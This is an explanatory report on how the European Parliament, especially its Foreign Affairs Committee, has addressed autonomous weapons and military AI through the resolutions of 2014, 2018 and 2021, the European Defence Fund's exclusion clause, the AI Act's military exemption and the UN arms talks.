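# The European Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee on military AI and international law

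## Who in the European Parliament deals with military AI, and what its resolutions can do

The European Parliament is the directly elected assembly of the European Union. Since February 2014 its members (MEPs) have asked European governments to ban weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. MEPs cannot impose such a ban themselves, because national governments, whose ministers meet in the Council, control EU foreign and defence policy. On most military questions the Parliament can only adopt resolutions, which state its position but are not binding.

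The Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET) follows military AI year after year, but others wrote the Parliament's best-known texts on it. Political groups, the Parliament's party blocs, tabled the armed drones resolution of 2014 and the autonomous weapons resolution of September 2018. The 2018 resolution passed by 566 votes to 47, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems*. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) wrote the Lebreton report of 2021, to which AFET contributed only an opinion.

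### The committees

*Committees of the European Parliament* lists 79 AFET members in July 2024, at the start of the current five-year term. The committee's chair is David McAllister, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, who took over from his party colleague Elmar Brok in 2017. The committee oversees the common foreign and security policy (CFSP), political relations with non-member countries and dealings with the United Nations. Until the end of 2024 it also covered defence, with the help of a subcommittee, according to EU Monitor's *Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET)*.

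That subcommittee, Security and Defence (SEDE), dates from 2004, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). The political groups disagreed about making it a full committee. In July 2024 the socialist MEP López told Euronews (2024) that a full committee would have a direct line to a future defence commissioner, while The Left rejected the idea outright. The Parliament made the change on 18 December 2024. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendment of Annex VI* records 448 votes to 161, with 40 abstentions, for a package that also gave public health its own committee. The new SEDE has 43 seats. At its first meeting, in January 2025, its members elected as chair Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, a German liberal who had led the Bundestag's defence committee.

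The European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024) divides the work between AFET and SEDE. AFET keeps the CFSP. SEDE took over the common security and defence policy (CSDP), which covers EU military and civilian missions, along with the European Defence Agency, defence research, the defence industry, and arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. On a plain reading, a treaty on autonomous weapons falls to SEDE, while the UN, where states would negotiate one, remains with AFET. The decision addresses this overlap only by requiring SEDE to cooperate with other committees, especially AFET. In the week SEDE first met, Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025) reported disputes over competences between SEDE and both AFET and the industry committee.

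JURI can take up military AI because its remit includes international law where the EU is affected. The Parliament's interest in autonomous weapons began in AFET's Subcommittee on Human Rights, which commissioned a legal study of drones and, in April 2013, held a hearing on them jointly with SEDE.

### Types of text and their force

MEPs have used six kinds of text to deal with military matters, and only one of them makes law.

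| Text | Who starts it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative report | A committee, with permission from the Parliament's leadership | Non-binding resolution |
| Committee opinion | A committee advising the one in charge of a report | Advice inside the Parliament |
| Group motion | Political groups, often to close a debate | Non-binding resolution |
| Recommendation | Usually AFET or SEDE, addressed to the Council or the High Representative | Non-binding, though the EU treaty provides for it |
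| Annual report | AFET on the CFSP, SEDE on the CSDP | Non-binding resolution |
| Co-decided legislation | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and the Council must both agree | Binding law |

Under Rule 55 of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, last updated in July 2025 (European Parliament, 2025), a committee needs authorisation from the Conference of Presidents (the Parliament's President and the group leaders) to draw up an own-initiative report. If two committees want the same subject, the Conference decides between them. In the full chamber, only the rapporteur (the MEP in charge of the draft) or a tenth of all members can propose amendments, although groups may table a rival text. Most of the wording therefore comes from the committee stage. These limits do not apply to annual reports.

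Group motions move much faster, because they need neither a rapporteur nor a committee vote. Five groups signed the joint motion on armed drones on 25 February 2014, and MEPs debated the subject the next day and voted the day after.

The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the 81st session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2026), drafted by AFET, is a recent recommendation that sets out what the Parliament wants from the Council, the Commission and the High Representative in New York. The *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025) is an example of an annual report. SEDE produced it as a full committee, under the Dutch rapporteur Thijs Reuten.

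None of these texts can compel a government, so their influence is political and depends partly on the size of the majority, which varies considerably. AFET's annual CFSP report passed in January 2026 by 392 votes to 179, with 83 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Implementation of the common foreign and security policy*. Only 49 members voted against the 2014 drones resolution.

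### Why the Parliament advises on policy but legislates on money

The Treaty on European Union limits the Parliament's role in the common foreign and security policy (CFSP). Under Article 24, the heads of government and the Council define this policy, normally by unanimity, so a single government can block a decision. The same article excludes legislative acts, so the Parliament cannot amend or reject bills as it can in other areas. Article 31 allows the Council to take some decisions by majority vote, but not those with military or defence implications.

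Article 36 requires the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, to consult MEPs regularly on the main aspects and basic choices of foreign and defence policy and to ensure that their views are "duly taken into consideration". It also allows MEPs to question the High Representative and the Council, make recommendations to them, and debate progress twice a year. However, proposals for decisions go to the Council, according to the list of the High Representative's functions in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Third Report*. MEPs can call for an EU position against autonomous weapons, but someone else must propose it and every member state must accept it.

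McAllister, writing as chair on AFET's website, notes that Parliament also has the power to consent to international agreements that the Commission negotiates for the EU. This power would probably be of little use on military AI, because the EU treaties don't require Parliament's consent for agreements that relate exclusively to the CFSP, and member states take part in UN arms treaties in their own right.

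Money for the defence industry follows different rules. The European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays for joint defence research and development, rests on treaty articles about industry and research, where the Parliament and the Council legislate together. MEPs could therefore negotiate the fund's 2021 regulation, which excludes certain autonomous weapons from funding. But Article 41(2) keeps the cost of military operations out of the EU budget, and in March 2025 the Commission proposed SAFE, a facility of up to €150 billion for joint arms purchases, as a regulation that the Council would adopt alone.

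### Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

An autonomous weapon performs what diplomats call the critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it, without a person doing either. Plenty of military machines navigate or land by themselves and raise no such issue. The usual vocabulary describes where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of decisions that ends in an attack. Suppose an army sends an armed drone to find a rocket launcher on a road that farmers also use:

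- With a human in the loop, the drone's software may pick out a likely launcher, but the drone cannot fire until an operator gives the order.
- With a human on the loop, the drone chooses the vehicle and starts the attack itself, while an operator watches and can call it off.
- With a human out of the loop, the drone searches the road, settles on a vehicle and strikes, and nobody checks the target first.

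These categories follow *Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots* (Melzer, 2013), the study that the human rights subcommittee had requested. Nils Melzer, a Swiss specialist in the law of armed conflict, further divided out-of-the-loop weapons into "automated" ones, which work in restricted and predefined settings, and "fully autonomous" ones, which can cope with open and unpredictable settings.

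He also doubted that a person on the loop has much control. Defences against incoming rockets and shells, such as the American C-RAM or Israel's Iron Dome, have a human supervisor in theory, but they have to detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, so in practice they work only in fully automatic mode. A supervisor with a few seconds to overrule a complex targeting decision cannot properly review the data behind it.

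International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties that matter most for such weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects, which on the imagined road means telling a launcher from a farm lorry. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, perhaps by waiting until a tractor has passed, and to treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. That comparison is the hardest to automate. As Melzer noted, a target's military value changes with its role and position, and no fixed set of criteria works satisfactorily in every case.

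### The Melzer study of May 2013

Drones were topical in 2013 because of the American campaign of targeted killing. Melzer cited estimates that about 350 CIA strikes in Pakistan killed 2,000 to 3,000 people between 2004 and 2012. Estimates of the civilian share of those deaths ranged from 20% to 90%.

Melzer's argument depends on the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a lawful one. A remotely controlled drone is lawful in itself because its operator can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. If it kills civilians unlawfully, the people who planned and flew the mission are at fault. Melzer concluded that the law already prohibited drones in fully autonomous mode, because it bans weapons that cannot be used in line with its rules on distinction, precaution and proportionality as indiscriminate. No drone in that mode could reliably tell civilians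 from fighters, take the necessary precautions or assess proportionality.

Melzer argued that even on battlefields without civilians, such as those where large formations fight in a desert or at sea, a machine would have to recognise medics, chaplains and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The military lawyer William Boothby, whom Melzer cites, thought autonomous attacks could be lawful in narrowly defined circumstances.

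Melzer's conclusion depends on what machines can do. He wrote of "current drone technology" and the "foreseeable future", and he expected truly autonomous systems to be decades away. If a later machine met the three duties as well as a trained soldier, his argument from indiscriminate effects would no longer rule it out. A ban on principle would need another basis, such as the view that a person ought to be accountable for each killing.

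Melzer held that a state remains liable for what its robots do, even where no individual is criminally to blame. A state might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseeable event beyond its control. He rejected that defence for any malfunction that was reasonably foreseeable from the system's design, but left open whether a genuinely unforeseen software fault could qualify.

He recommended that the EU proceed in stages rather than seek an immediate ban. It should first declare transparency, accountability and the rule of law in the use of unmanned weapons a priority of its foreign policy, and hold its own members to the same standard. At the same time, it should open talks between governments on the law for existing systems and on limits for more autonomous ones. It should work towards a binding treaty or a non-binding code of conduct only after that, based on what states had agreed.

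### The armed drones resolution of February 2014

MEPs went further nine months later, on 27 February 2014, when they passed the European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), signed by the centre-right, socialist, liberal, Green and left groups, cites both the study and the 2013 hearing. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots believed the resolution was the Parliament's first call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

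The call takes up one sub-clause in a text mainly about drone strikes. MEPs asked the High Representative, the member states and the Council to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which they described as weapons that "enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". The ban would apply before any weapon is in service, but the text does not mention export or stockpiling. It also does not define human intervention. Under a literal reading, a drone strikes without intervention if its supervisor only watches, even though the supervisor could have stopped it. The ban would not cover remotely piloted drones, for which MEPs wanted a common EU position and inclusion in arms control agreements.

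The text is longer and stricter on targeted killing. MEPs called on governments to oppose and ban extrajudicial targeted killings, and not to carry out unlawful ones or help other states do so. Melzer had given the legal basis for not helping, which is that a state that knowingly supplies intelligence or logistics for unlawful strikes becomes responsible too. But the resolution also declares that a strike on another country's territory, outside a declared war, violates international law unless that country or the UN Security Council has consented. The Parliament left out self-defence, which Melzer had included in his list of justifications and thought could extend to armed groups abroad. A government defending such strikes would be most likely to rely on self-defence.

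The adopted version, the European Parliament's *Utilisation de drones armés* (2014), also has a recital, not in the joint motion, on the rule in Article 41(2) that the EU budget cannot fund military operations. MEPs wanted the Commission to report on EU funding for drone research. By then, seven member states had asked the European Defence Agency to study a jointly built drone that could strike military targets.

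From 2014 on, the Parliament repeatedly called for a common position on armed drones. Those calls are the starting point of a June 2017 study catalogued under the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), which briefs MEPs.

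## The 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons and the Lebreton report of 2021

Before 2018, the Parliament had called for a ban on autonomous weapons only in short passages of texts on other subjects, such as the 2014 resolution on armed drones. The Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Greens and regionalists, wanted a debate and a resolution on the weapons themselves. The day before the vote, it wrote in a press release, *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots*, that it had pressed the other groups for months to agree. The Parliament moved the debate and vote from early July to 11 and 12 September 2018, according to Parltrack, an independent database of parliamentary records. The new dates fell just after a round of UN talks in Geneva and two months before states were due to decide whether to continue those talks.

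Campaigners outside the Parliament had been at work for longer. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the Stop Killer Robots coalition, surveyed European governments' positions in 2017 and helped organise public debates and meetings with parliamentarians, according to its *European parliament for killer robot ban*. The Greens' motion cites the coalition by name. The adopted resolution cites warnings from AI researchers and companies, in a passage quoted in CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a notice from an AI research centre at Berkeley. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter in 2015, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies signed another in 2017. A further 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals had pledged never to develop, produce or use such weapons. It is hard to tell whether the lobbying changed any votes,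 since the centre-right and socialist groups had already signed the call for a ban in 2014.

### Seven motions and one joint text

MEPs tabled seven motions, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim Report of Proceedings* (2018). Six groups then agreed on a joint text: the centre-right EPP, the socialist S&D, the liberal ALDE, the Greens/EFA, the left-wing GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. Agence Europe and the official English summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), name these six as the sponsors. The French summary, the European Parliament's *Résolution sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes* (2018), adds the conservative ECR. The most likely explanation is that ECR tabled the seventh motion but stayed out of the compromise.

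Although this was not an AFET report, senior AFET members helped to shape it. Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018), in *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, set out the EPP's position, and the signatories included David McAllister, AFET's chair, and Elmar Brok, his predecessor. Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues (2018), in *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen*, did the same for the Greens. The two groups started a long way apart:

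| | Greens' motion | EPP's motion | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a weapon a LAWS | It selects and attacks targets without significant human intervention | Its design lets it change its own logic, disregard its original task and modify its rules of engagement, all without a person | It lacks meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
| What the EU should seek | An international ban | A common position with provisions on human control | A common position by November 2018, and talks on a treaty banning LAWS |
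| Weapons already in service | No provision | None in EU or allied forces is a LAWS, and defences against missiles, munitions and aircraft do not count | None that EU forces operate is a LAWS |

The EPP's definition would have covered very little. A drone that searches a road for a rocket launcher, chooses a vehicle and fires would not count as a LAWS if it kept to the task its operators gave it, because it would not have disregarded its orders or modified its rules. The adopted definition does cover this drone, because nobody controls the choice of target or the attack.

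Two days after the vote, Greens/EFA (2018) described the joint text as "based on our ideas". That is fair for the ban, the November deadline and the demand to keep such weapons out of EU defence funding, which were all in the Greens' motion. But the EPP's motion contained almost the same statement that human involvement and oversight are central to lethal decisions, as well as the statement that EU forces operate no LAWS.

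That statement about EU forces in effect exempts existing equipment. Eugen Freund, an Austrian socialist, reminded the chamber that weapons already on the market could track and destroy incoming missiles without human intervention. MEPs had declared that such a weapon is not a LAWS if an EU force operates it, whatever the definition implies. The EPP's motion justified treating these weapons differently on the grounds that they protect a force's own platforms, troops and population against fast-moving threats. It also called for human operators to take any decision to attack an aircraft with people on board.

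The lower limit of the definition is also unclear. MEPs wrote that LAWS range from "missiles capable of selective targeting" to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. A missile that chooses among several ships after launch might fall into the first category, and weapons of roughly that kind already exist. The EPP, however, had said that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist.

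MEPs did not define how much control counts as meaningful, but they did specify when it must exist. The resolution calls for control over the critical functions "including during deployment", in a passage quoted in Conn's *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (2018). This contradicts the view of the Dutch government, which, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018), thought at the time that good programming before a weapon is deployed could be enough.

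The resolution gives both legal and practical reasons for a ban. MEPs feared an uncontrolled arms race and warned that bad code or an enemy cyber-attack could make a weapon malfunction. They also wanted the EU to take a common position in disarmament talks and to draw on experts, academics and civil society.

### Mogherini's answer

Federica Mogherini, then the High Representative, spoke in the debate on 11 September. Her diplomatic service, the EEAS, labelled one link to the speech 10 September, but the verbatim record is for the 11th. Psaledakis (2018) reported for Reuters that she told MEPs the debate might look like science fiction but was not.

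The EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018) summarises Mogherini's position in four points. International law applies to all weapons. People must decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the right place to discuss regulation. Finally, policy should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI. The EEAS wrote that the resolution reflected this position. The resolution did reflect it on human control, but MEPs chiefly wanted a ban, and none of the four points includes one.

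Neena Gill, a British socialist, asked Mogherini how the Commission and the EEAS defined meaningful human control, and what type and degree of control they had in mind. Mogherini replied, without giving a definition, that the meaning of LAWS itself was still unclear and that human control was the element to define. She said states had not agreed on any regulatory measure, whether a binding instrument or a political declaration, and she wanted to settle the content first. Otherwise the result might be "an empty instrument that is not supported by the most relevant actors". This is a serious objection to demanding a treaty straight away, because a ban would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join it. But waiting for those powers to agree gives each of them a say over whether there are any rules at all.

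Mogherini had set up a Global Tech Panel for technical advice, which brought together people from the technology world and foreign policy officials. It first met in June 2018 and was due to meet again in New York that September. Its members included some of the AI experts who had spoken out most strongly about autonomous weapons. She also planned to put the subject on the agenda of EU defence ministers.

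Most speakers supported the resolution but wanted different things from it. Arne Lietz, a German socialist, wanted an international ban and cited chemical weapons as the precedent. Fabio Massimo Castaldo, speaking for EFDD, would have accepted either a prohibition or a near-total restriction on use. Sabine Lösing of GUE/NGL demanded a complete ban and accused the Parliament's negotiator of letting autonomous weapons into the EU's armaments programme. Michael Gahler, the first signatory of the EPP's motion, backed Mogherini's approach and a common position, and did not mention a ban. Psaledakis also reported worries among MEPs that rules might slow civilian AI research and that the EU would be less safe if it gave up such weapons while others kept them. The EPP had made the second point at length in its motion, warning that too many "self-imposed restrictions" could make Europe lose its technological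 edge.

The text passed the next day with 566 votes, more than four-fifths of those cast. A group's signature is only a rough guide to how its members voted. The roll calls published by the European Parliament (2018) show that EFDD, for instance, had split less than two minutes earlier over a resolution on the rule of law in Hungary. They also list Gilles Lebreton, a French member who would write the Parliament's next major text on the subject, under the far-right ENF, the only political group that neither summary names as a sponsor.

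### The Lebreton report and AFET's part in it

In January 2020 the Parliament announced that JURI would draw up an own-initiative report on AI and international law, covering both civil and military uses. JURI's rapporteur was Lebreton, who by then belonged to Identity and Democracy (ID), ENF's successor. AFET, whose rapporteur was the Estonian liberal Urmas Paet, took part as an associated committee, a stronger role than that of an ordinary adviser. The procedure file, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, dates AFET's opinion to 9 July 2020, five days before Lebreton's draft report. JURI approved the report on 10 December, and the full Parliament adopted it on 20 January 2021.

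Several points from Paet's draft opinion, which Parltrack reproduces through the amendments to it, reappear in the final resolution:

- Military AI must stay within the "strict limits" of international law and international humanitarian law.
- People remain responsible for what AI systems do. Paet had written that machines can under no circumstances be held accountable.
- Designers and users must allow for cyber-attacks, interference and the risk that outsiders acquire the technology.
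- Weapons must meet a "minimum set of requirements". In Paet's draft these included telling combatants from non-combatants, causing no indiscriminate effects or unnecessary suffering, and having no bias or biased training data.

The wording is close enough that AFET was probably the source for at least some of this. Paet's draft also asked states to assess what AI-enabled weapons could add to their security, in particular by reducing human error and so helping armies to comply with humanitarian law. That is an argument against banning such weapons on principle. If a machine mistook fewer farm lorries for rocket launchers than tired soldiers do, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths.

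The adopted resolution has a general rule for AI and a stricter one for weapons. Under the general rule, a person must at all times have the means to correct, halt or disable a system if it behaves unexpectedly or if someone attacks, interferes with or acquires it. People remain responsible for automated decisions, and it must be possible to identify the person responsible for each one. For weapons, the resolution repeats the call for a ban on "killer robots" and asks for an EU-wide strategy against LAWS. It also declares LAWS lawful only as a last resort and under strict human control. In *No ‘human-out-of-the-loop' for autonomous weapons, says new European Parliament report*, Tigner reported for the defence publisher Janes that JURI's version called for an international ban on human-out-of-the-loop LAWS.

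The civil part of the resolution covers courts, health care and transport. In it, Parliament asks the Commission to assess a moratorium on facial recognition and calls for a ban on mass social scoring by public authorities.

### What human control means in the two texts

In 2018 MEPs required meaningful human control over two acts, selecting a target and attacking it. In 2021 they described human control as a power to intervene in the system as a whole. The later version is more concrete, since an engineer can check whether a weapon has a working stop command, but it may be less strict. If a drone picks a vehicle and begins its attack while an operator watches, her ability to halt it satisfies the 2021 rule. But if all she does is decline to press a button, it is doubtful that she has meaningful control over the selection of the target, as the 2018 text requires.

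The 2021 rule resembles the one the EPP had proposed in 2018. Gahler and colleagues would have called control meaningful if the operator could change the weapon's task or end an engagement to comply with humanitarian law. Under both versions, the supervisor may have too little time to judge, a weakness Melzer had identified in supervised weapons. Paet's draft partly addressed this problem by calling for an operator who fully understands the situation and can notice when circumstances change.

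The 2021 rule on last-resort use is difficult to reconcile with the 2018 definition of a LAWS as a weapon without meaningful human control. If the term keeps that meaning, the rule allows these weapons only if they are under human control. No weapon could meet that condition, so the rule would amount to a complete ban, and the provision for last-resort use would never apply.

The 2021 rule makes sense only if one of its terms has changed meaning since 2018. LAWS could now mean any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, even under human supervision. The resolution partly supports this reading, because it refers to LAWS "capable of attack without meaningful human control", and the last four words would be redundant under the 2018 definition. Alternatively, "human control" could now mean only the power to halt the weapon, rather than control over its critical functions. The policy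 is much the same under either reading. It bans weapons with a human out of the loop but accepts that weapons with a human on the loop can be lawful, though only as a last resort. The Parliament had left the status of supervised weapons unsettled in 2018, but in 2021 it accepted some of them in the same text that repeated its call for a ban.

The MEPs' "last resort" condition is unusual because it goes beyond existing law. The duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality limit how an army uses a lawful weapon, but they do not require it to try every other weapon first. The phrase is also open to dispute, since a commander could claim to have reached the last resort whenever communications fail or enemy missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond.

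### Why the majority shrank

The Lebreton resolution passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Turnout was almost the same as in 2018 (690 members compared with 686), but support had fallen to 53% and votes against had risen from 47 to 274. The 2019 election and the departure of the British members in 2020 had changed the Parliament's membership. The new resolution also covered more subjects, so a member who agreed with every line on weapons could still vote against it because of its passages on facial recognition or the courts.

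The rapporteur's politics were another possible reason, since he belonged to the far-right ID group and the centrist and left-wing groups generally try to avoid supporting the far right. But the other groups did not boycott the report. According to Parltrack, the EPP, S&D, the liberal Renew group, the Greens, ECR and the left all appointed shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow and negotiate a text for their groups. ID held about a tenth of the seats, so most of the 364 votes for the report must have come from outside the group.

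MEPs also disagreed about the content. Before the final vote, they held separate roll calls on seven paragraphs, four of them in two parts, and on one amendment. The 67 amendments to Paet's draft opinion show more clearly what divided members on defence, but they date from 2020 and cannot show why anyone voted as they did in January 2021.

Some of these amendments were much stricter than the final resolution. One would have stated that no AI system, military or otherwise, may ever automatically decide to end a human life. Another called on Russia and the United States to stop designing, prototyping and producing LAWS. A third asked the members of the UN Security Council to classify fully autonomous armed drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, on the ground that they cannot fully distinguish civilian from military targets. A fourth recalled that the Parliament had called for a ban in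 2014 and 2018. Supporters of these amendments had good reason to find the last-resort rule too weak, because it implies that some LAWS are lawful.

Other amendments reflected a fear that Europe would restrict its own defence too much. One predicted that authoritarian states would reject the EU's human-centred rules and seek military superiority at the member states' expense. Another stated that any response to legal concerns about war crimes must also respect countries' strategic autonomy and ability to defend themselves. Some called for more investment in European military AI and for common standards within NATO. One described reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, as a critical asset in military campaigns.

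Lebreton's position lay between these camps. Tigner reported that he accepted military AI provided that a person could correct, halt or disable it, and that he wanted each decision to be traceable to the person who made it, so that this person could answer for it. Traceability partly addresses the fear that nobody would be accountable for a machine's mistakes. It does less to satisfy members who wanted a person to choose every target, because an army can trace an attack to the officer who launched the weapon even if that officer never saw the target.

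## What became of the demands in defence funding, EU law and UN arms talks

MEPs got more of what they wanted in defence funding than in AI law or diplomacy. In September 2018 they asked the EU to keep LAWS out of its defence programmes, and since 2021 the European Defence Fund (EDF) regulation has barred grants for some of these weapons. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the first binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek works at the Parliament as a data protection lawyer but wrote in a personal capacity for Article 36, a non-profit that tries to reduce harm from weapons.

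### How the exclusion got into the Defence Fund

The Commission proposed the fund in June 2018, three months before the resolution. Its draft mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but imposes no duties. The recital made their eligibility depend on how international law developed. As no treaty dealt specifically with such weapons, this excluded very little. MEPs then added an exclusion to the binding part of the text. Their first version, which Turek quotes, took over the 2018 resolution's definition of a LAWS almost unchanged. The wording changed again before the Parliament and the Council agreed on the law:

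| | Commission's recital | Parliament's first version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing human control | Any control over the decision to engage | Meaningful control over selecting and attacking | The possibility of meaningful control over selecting and engaging |
| Target | Not specified, but the strike is lethal | Individual targets | Humans |
| Consequence | Eligibility follows international law | No EDF money | No EDF money, with an exception for some defensive systems |

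The final wording is in Article 10(6) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021). It denies support to lethal autonomous weapons that operate "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" during "strikes against humans". The word "possibility" weakens the test, because a weapon with both supervised and fully autonomous modes might pass, whichever mode an army later uses. The exclusion covers only strikes against humans, so it leaves out weapons that attack radars, ships or other machines. The EU may also still pay for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes", which protects projects such as missile defences. The regulation defines 24 terms, but not meaningful human control or countermeasures.

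The exclusion probably covers research too, which gets a third of the fund's roughly €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, but the wording leaves some doubt. Article 10(6) mentions only actions "for the development of" the weapons. However, the article is in the part of the regulation that covers both research and development. It also uses the same phrase for weapons that international law already prohibits, and lawmakers can hardly have meant to pay for research on those.

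Suppose companies from Germany, Italy and Estonia apply for a grant to develop the drone that searches a road for rocket launchers. The exclusion does not apply if the drone sends a picture of each launcher to an operator, who has time to study it and must approve the attack. But the fund cannot support the project if the companies redesign the drone to recognise armed people by their shape and body heat, choose one and attack, with no link that would let an operator intervene.

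A drone that attacks launchers without an operator is harder to classify, because three soldiers may be sitting in the launcher's cab. The regulation leaves open whether a strike is "against humans" only when the software aims at people, or also when the strike will kill the crew. Under the first reading, the EU can fund this drone, although the 2018 resolution would class it as a LAWS. Under the second, the EU cannot fund it.

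### How the Commission checks projects

Article 7 requires applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment, which the Commission screens with the help of independent experts before it signs a funding agreement. Proposals that raise serious ethical issues go through a fuller assessment. The Commission can attach conditions to a grant, and it must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. According to Turek, applicants have to state which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether the AI could make it indiscriminate. Where AI supports a human decision, they must also explain how people will keep meaningful control.

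ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups opposed to the arms trade, regards the self-assessments as little more than box-ticking. It adds that several MEPs and the European Ombudsman have complained about the secrecy of the ethics checks, and considers it suspicious that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 call for projects. The lack of exclusions is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because it concerns exclusions under the EU's general financial rules, and perhaps nobody applied for money to build a forbidden weapon.

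The regulation partly addresses the complaint by making the Commission responsible for the screening and requiring the procedure to be "as transparent as possible". But even Turek, who welcomes the exclusion, wants EDF officials to explain in international talks how they apply the test. Until they do, outsiders cannot judge how strict the test is.

Turek largely agrees with the critics that the clause is too narrow. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots want a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, including those under some human control, and Turek writes that the clause should not be the end point. She defends it on the grounds that 27 governments have accepted in law that machines attacking people are a special concern. Some of those governments had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in arms talks.

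The clause restricts only what the EU pays for, so a government can still fund an excluded weapon from its own budget. The EU also does not own the products it helps to develop, so a company could later add a fully autonomous mode at its own expense, unless its funding agreement forbids that.

The Parliament probably caused this result. The Commission had proposed only a recital, and MEPs turned it into a prohibition using words from their own resolution. The fact that all 27 governments voted for the regulation means less than Turek suggests, because they were voting on a fund worth billions and few would have rejected it over one paragraph. The clause was also easier to accept because its wording was narrower and governments could still spend national money as they liked.

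### What happens to the exclusion after 2027

The EDF runs until the end of 2027. The Commission's proposal for a European Competitiveness Fund would repeal the EDF regulation, and Article 10(6) limits only "support from the Fund", meaning the EDF. The exclusion will therefore continue only if the Parliament and the Council write it into the new law.

The same is true of AGILE, a planned programme for rapid defence innovation in fields such as AI and robotics. SEDE and the industry committee adopted their position on it in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026). They want simpler rules for start-ups and small companies, and they want Ukraine to be able to buy any resulting product. AGILE has its own regulation, so the EDF's exclusion does not automatically apply to it. MEPs are in a strong position because neither law can pass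 without them.

The EDF may not support weapons that international law prohibits, so an international treaty could widen the exclusion without any change to the EDF regulation. Eligibility should follow developments in international law, according to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*.

### The AI Act's military exemption

The Lebreton resolution of 2021 asked for human control over both civil and military AI, but general EU law includes this demand only for civil AI. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its technology, and covers private contractors as well as armies. Image-recognition software sold only for military targeting is exempt, for example, but the Act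 applies if the manufacturer also sells it to police forces for searching video footage.

Someone who oversees a high-risk civilian system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The Lebreton resolution called for people to have that power over every system, including weapons, but the rule does not cover armed drones.

A recital in the Act gives three reasons for the exemption: national security is the responsibility of each member state, defence policy has its own chapter in the EU treaty, and public international law is the more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The third reason would be more convincing if international law had specific rules on autonomous weapons. Because it has none, the exemption in practice leaves the problem to the UN talks.

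MEPs did not contest the military exemption in the EU's AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 kept that wording. The Parliament did oppose the Council's wish to exempt national security as well, but the Council largely got its way. MEPs had some reason to avoid a dispute over weapons, because the Act is mainly a single-market law and would have been a weak legal basis for rules on how armies use force.

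The Commission replies in writing to the Parliament's resolutions, and its reply to the Lebreton resolution has the reference SP(2021)223. Such replies have no legal force. The AI Act proposal, which the Commission published three months after the vote, mattered more. It contained a ban on social scoring by public authorities and limits on facial recognition by the police, both subjects that MEPs had raised. But the Commission was already moving in that direction, since its expert group had recommended a ban on mass scoring in 2019. The Commission had also left military AI out of its white paper of February 2020, almost a year before the resolution, and MEPs did not persuade it to change that position.

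### The EU's position in the arms talks

In 2018 MEPs gave the High Representative and the Council two months to reach a common position on LAWS. The Council missed the deadline, and governments continued to disagree about how far to restrict these weapons. EU statements at the CCW have built on the points Mogherini made in 2018 about international law, human decisions and accountability, which a government can accept while still opposing a treaty.

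The EU's role in Geneva is small. All 27 member states are parties to the CCW, but the EU itself has taken part only as an observer since 1995 (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). It can speak but cannot block a decision. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

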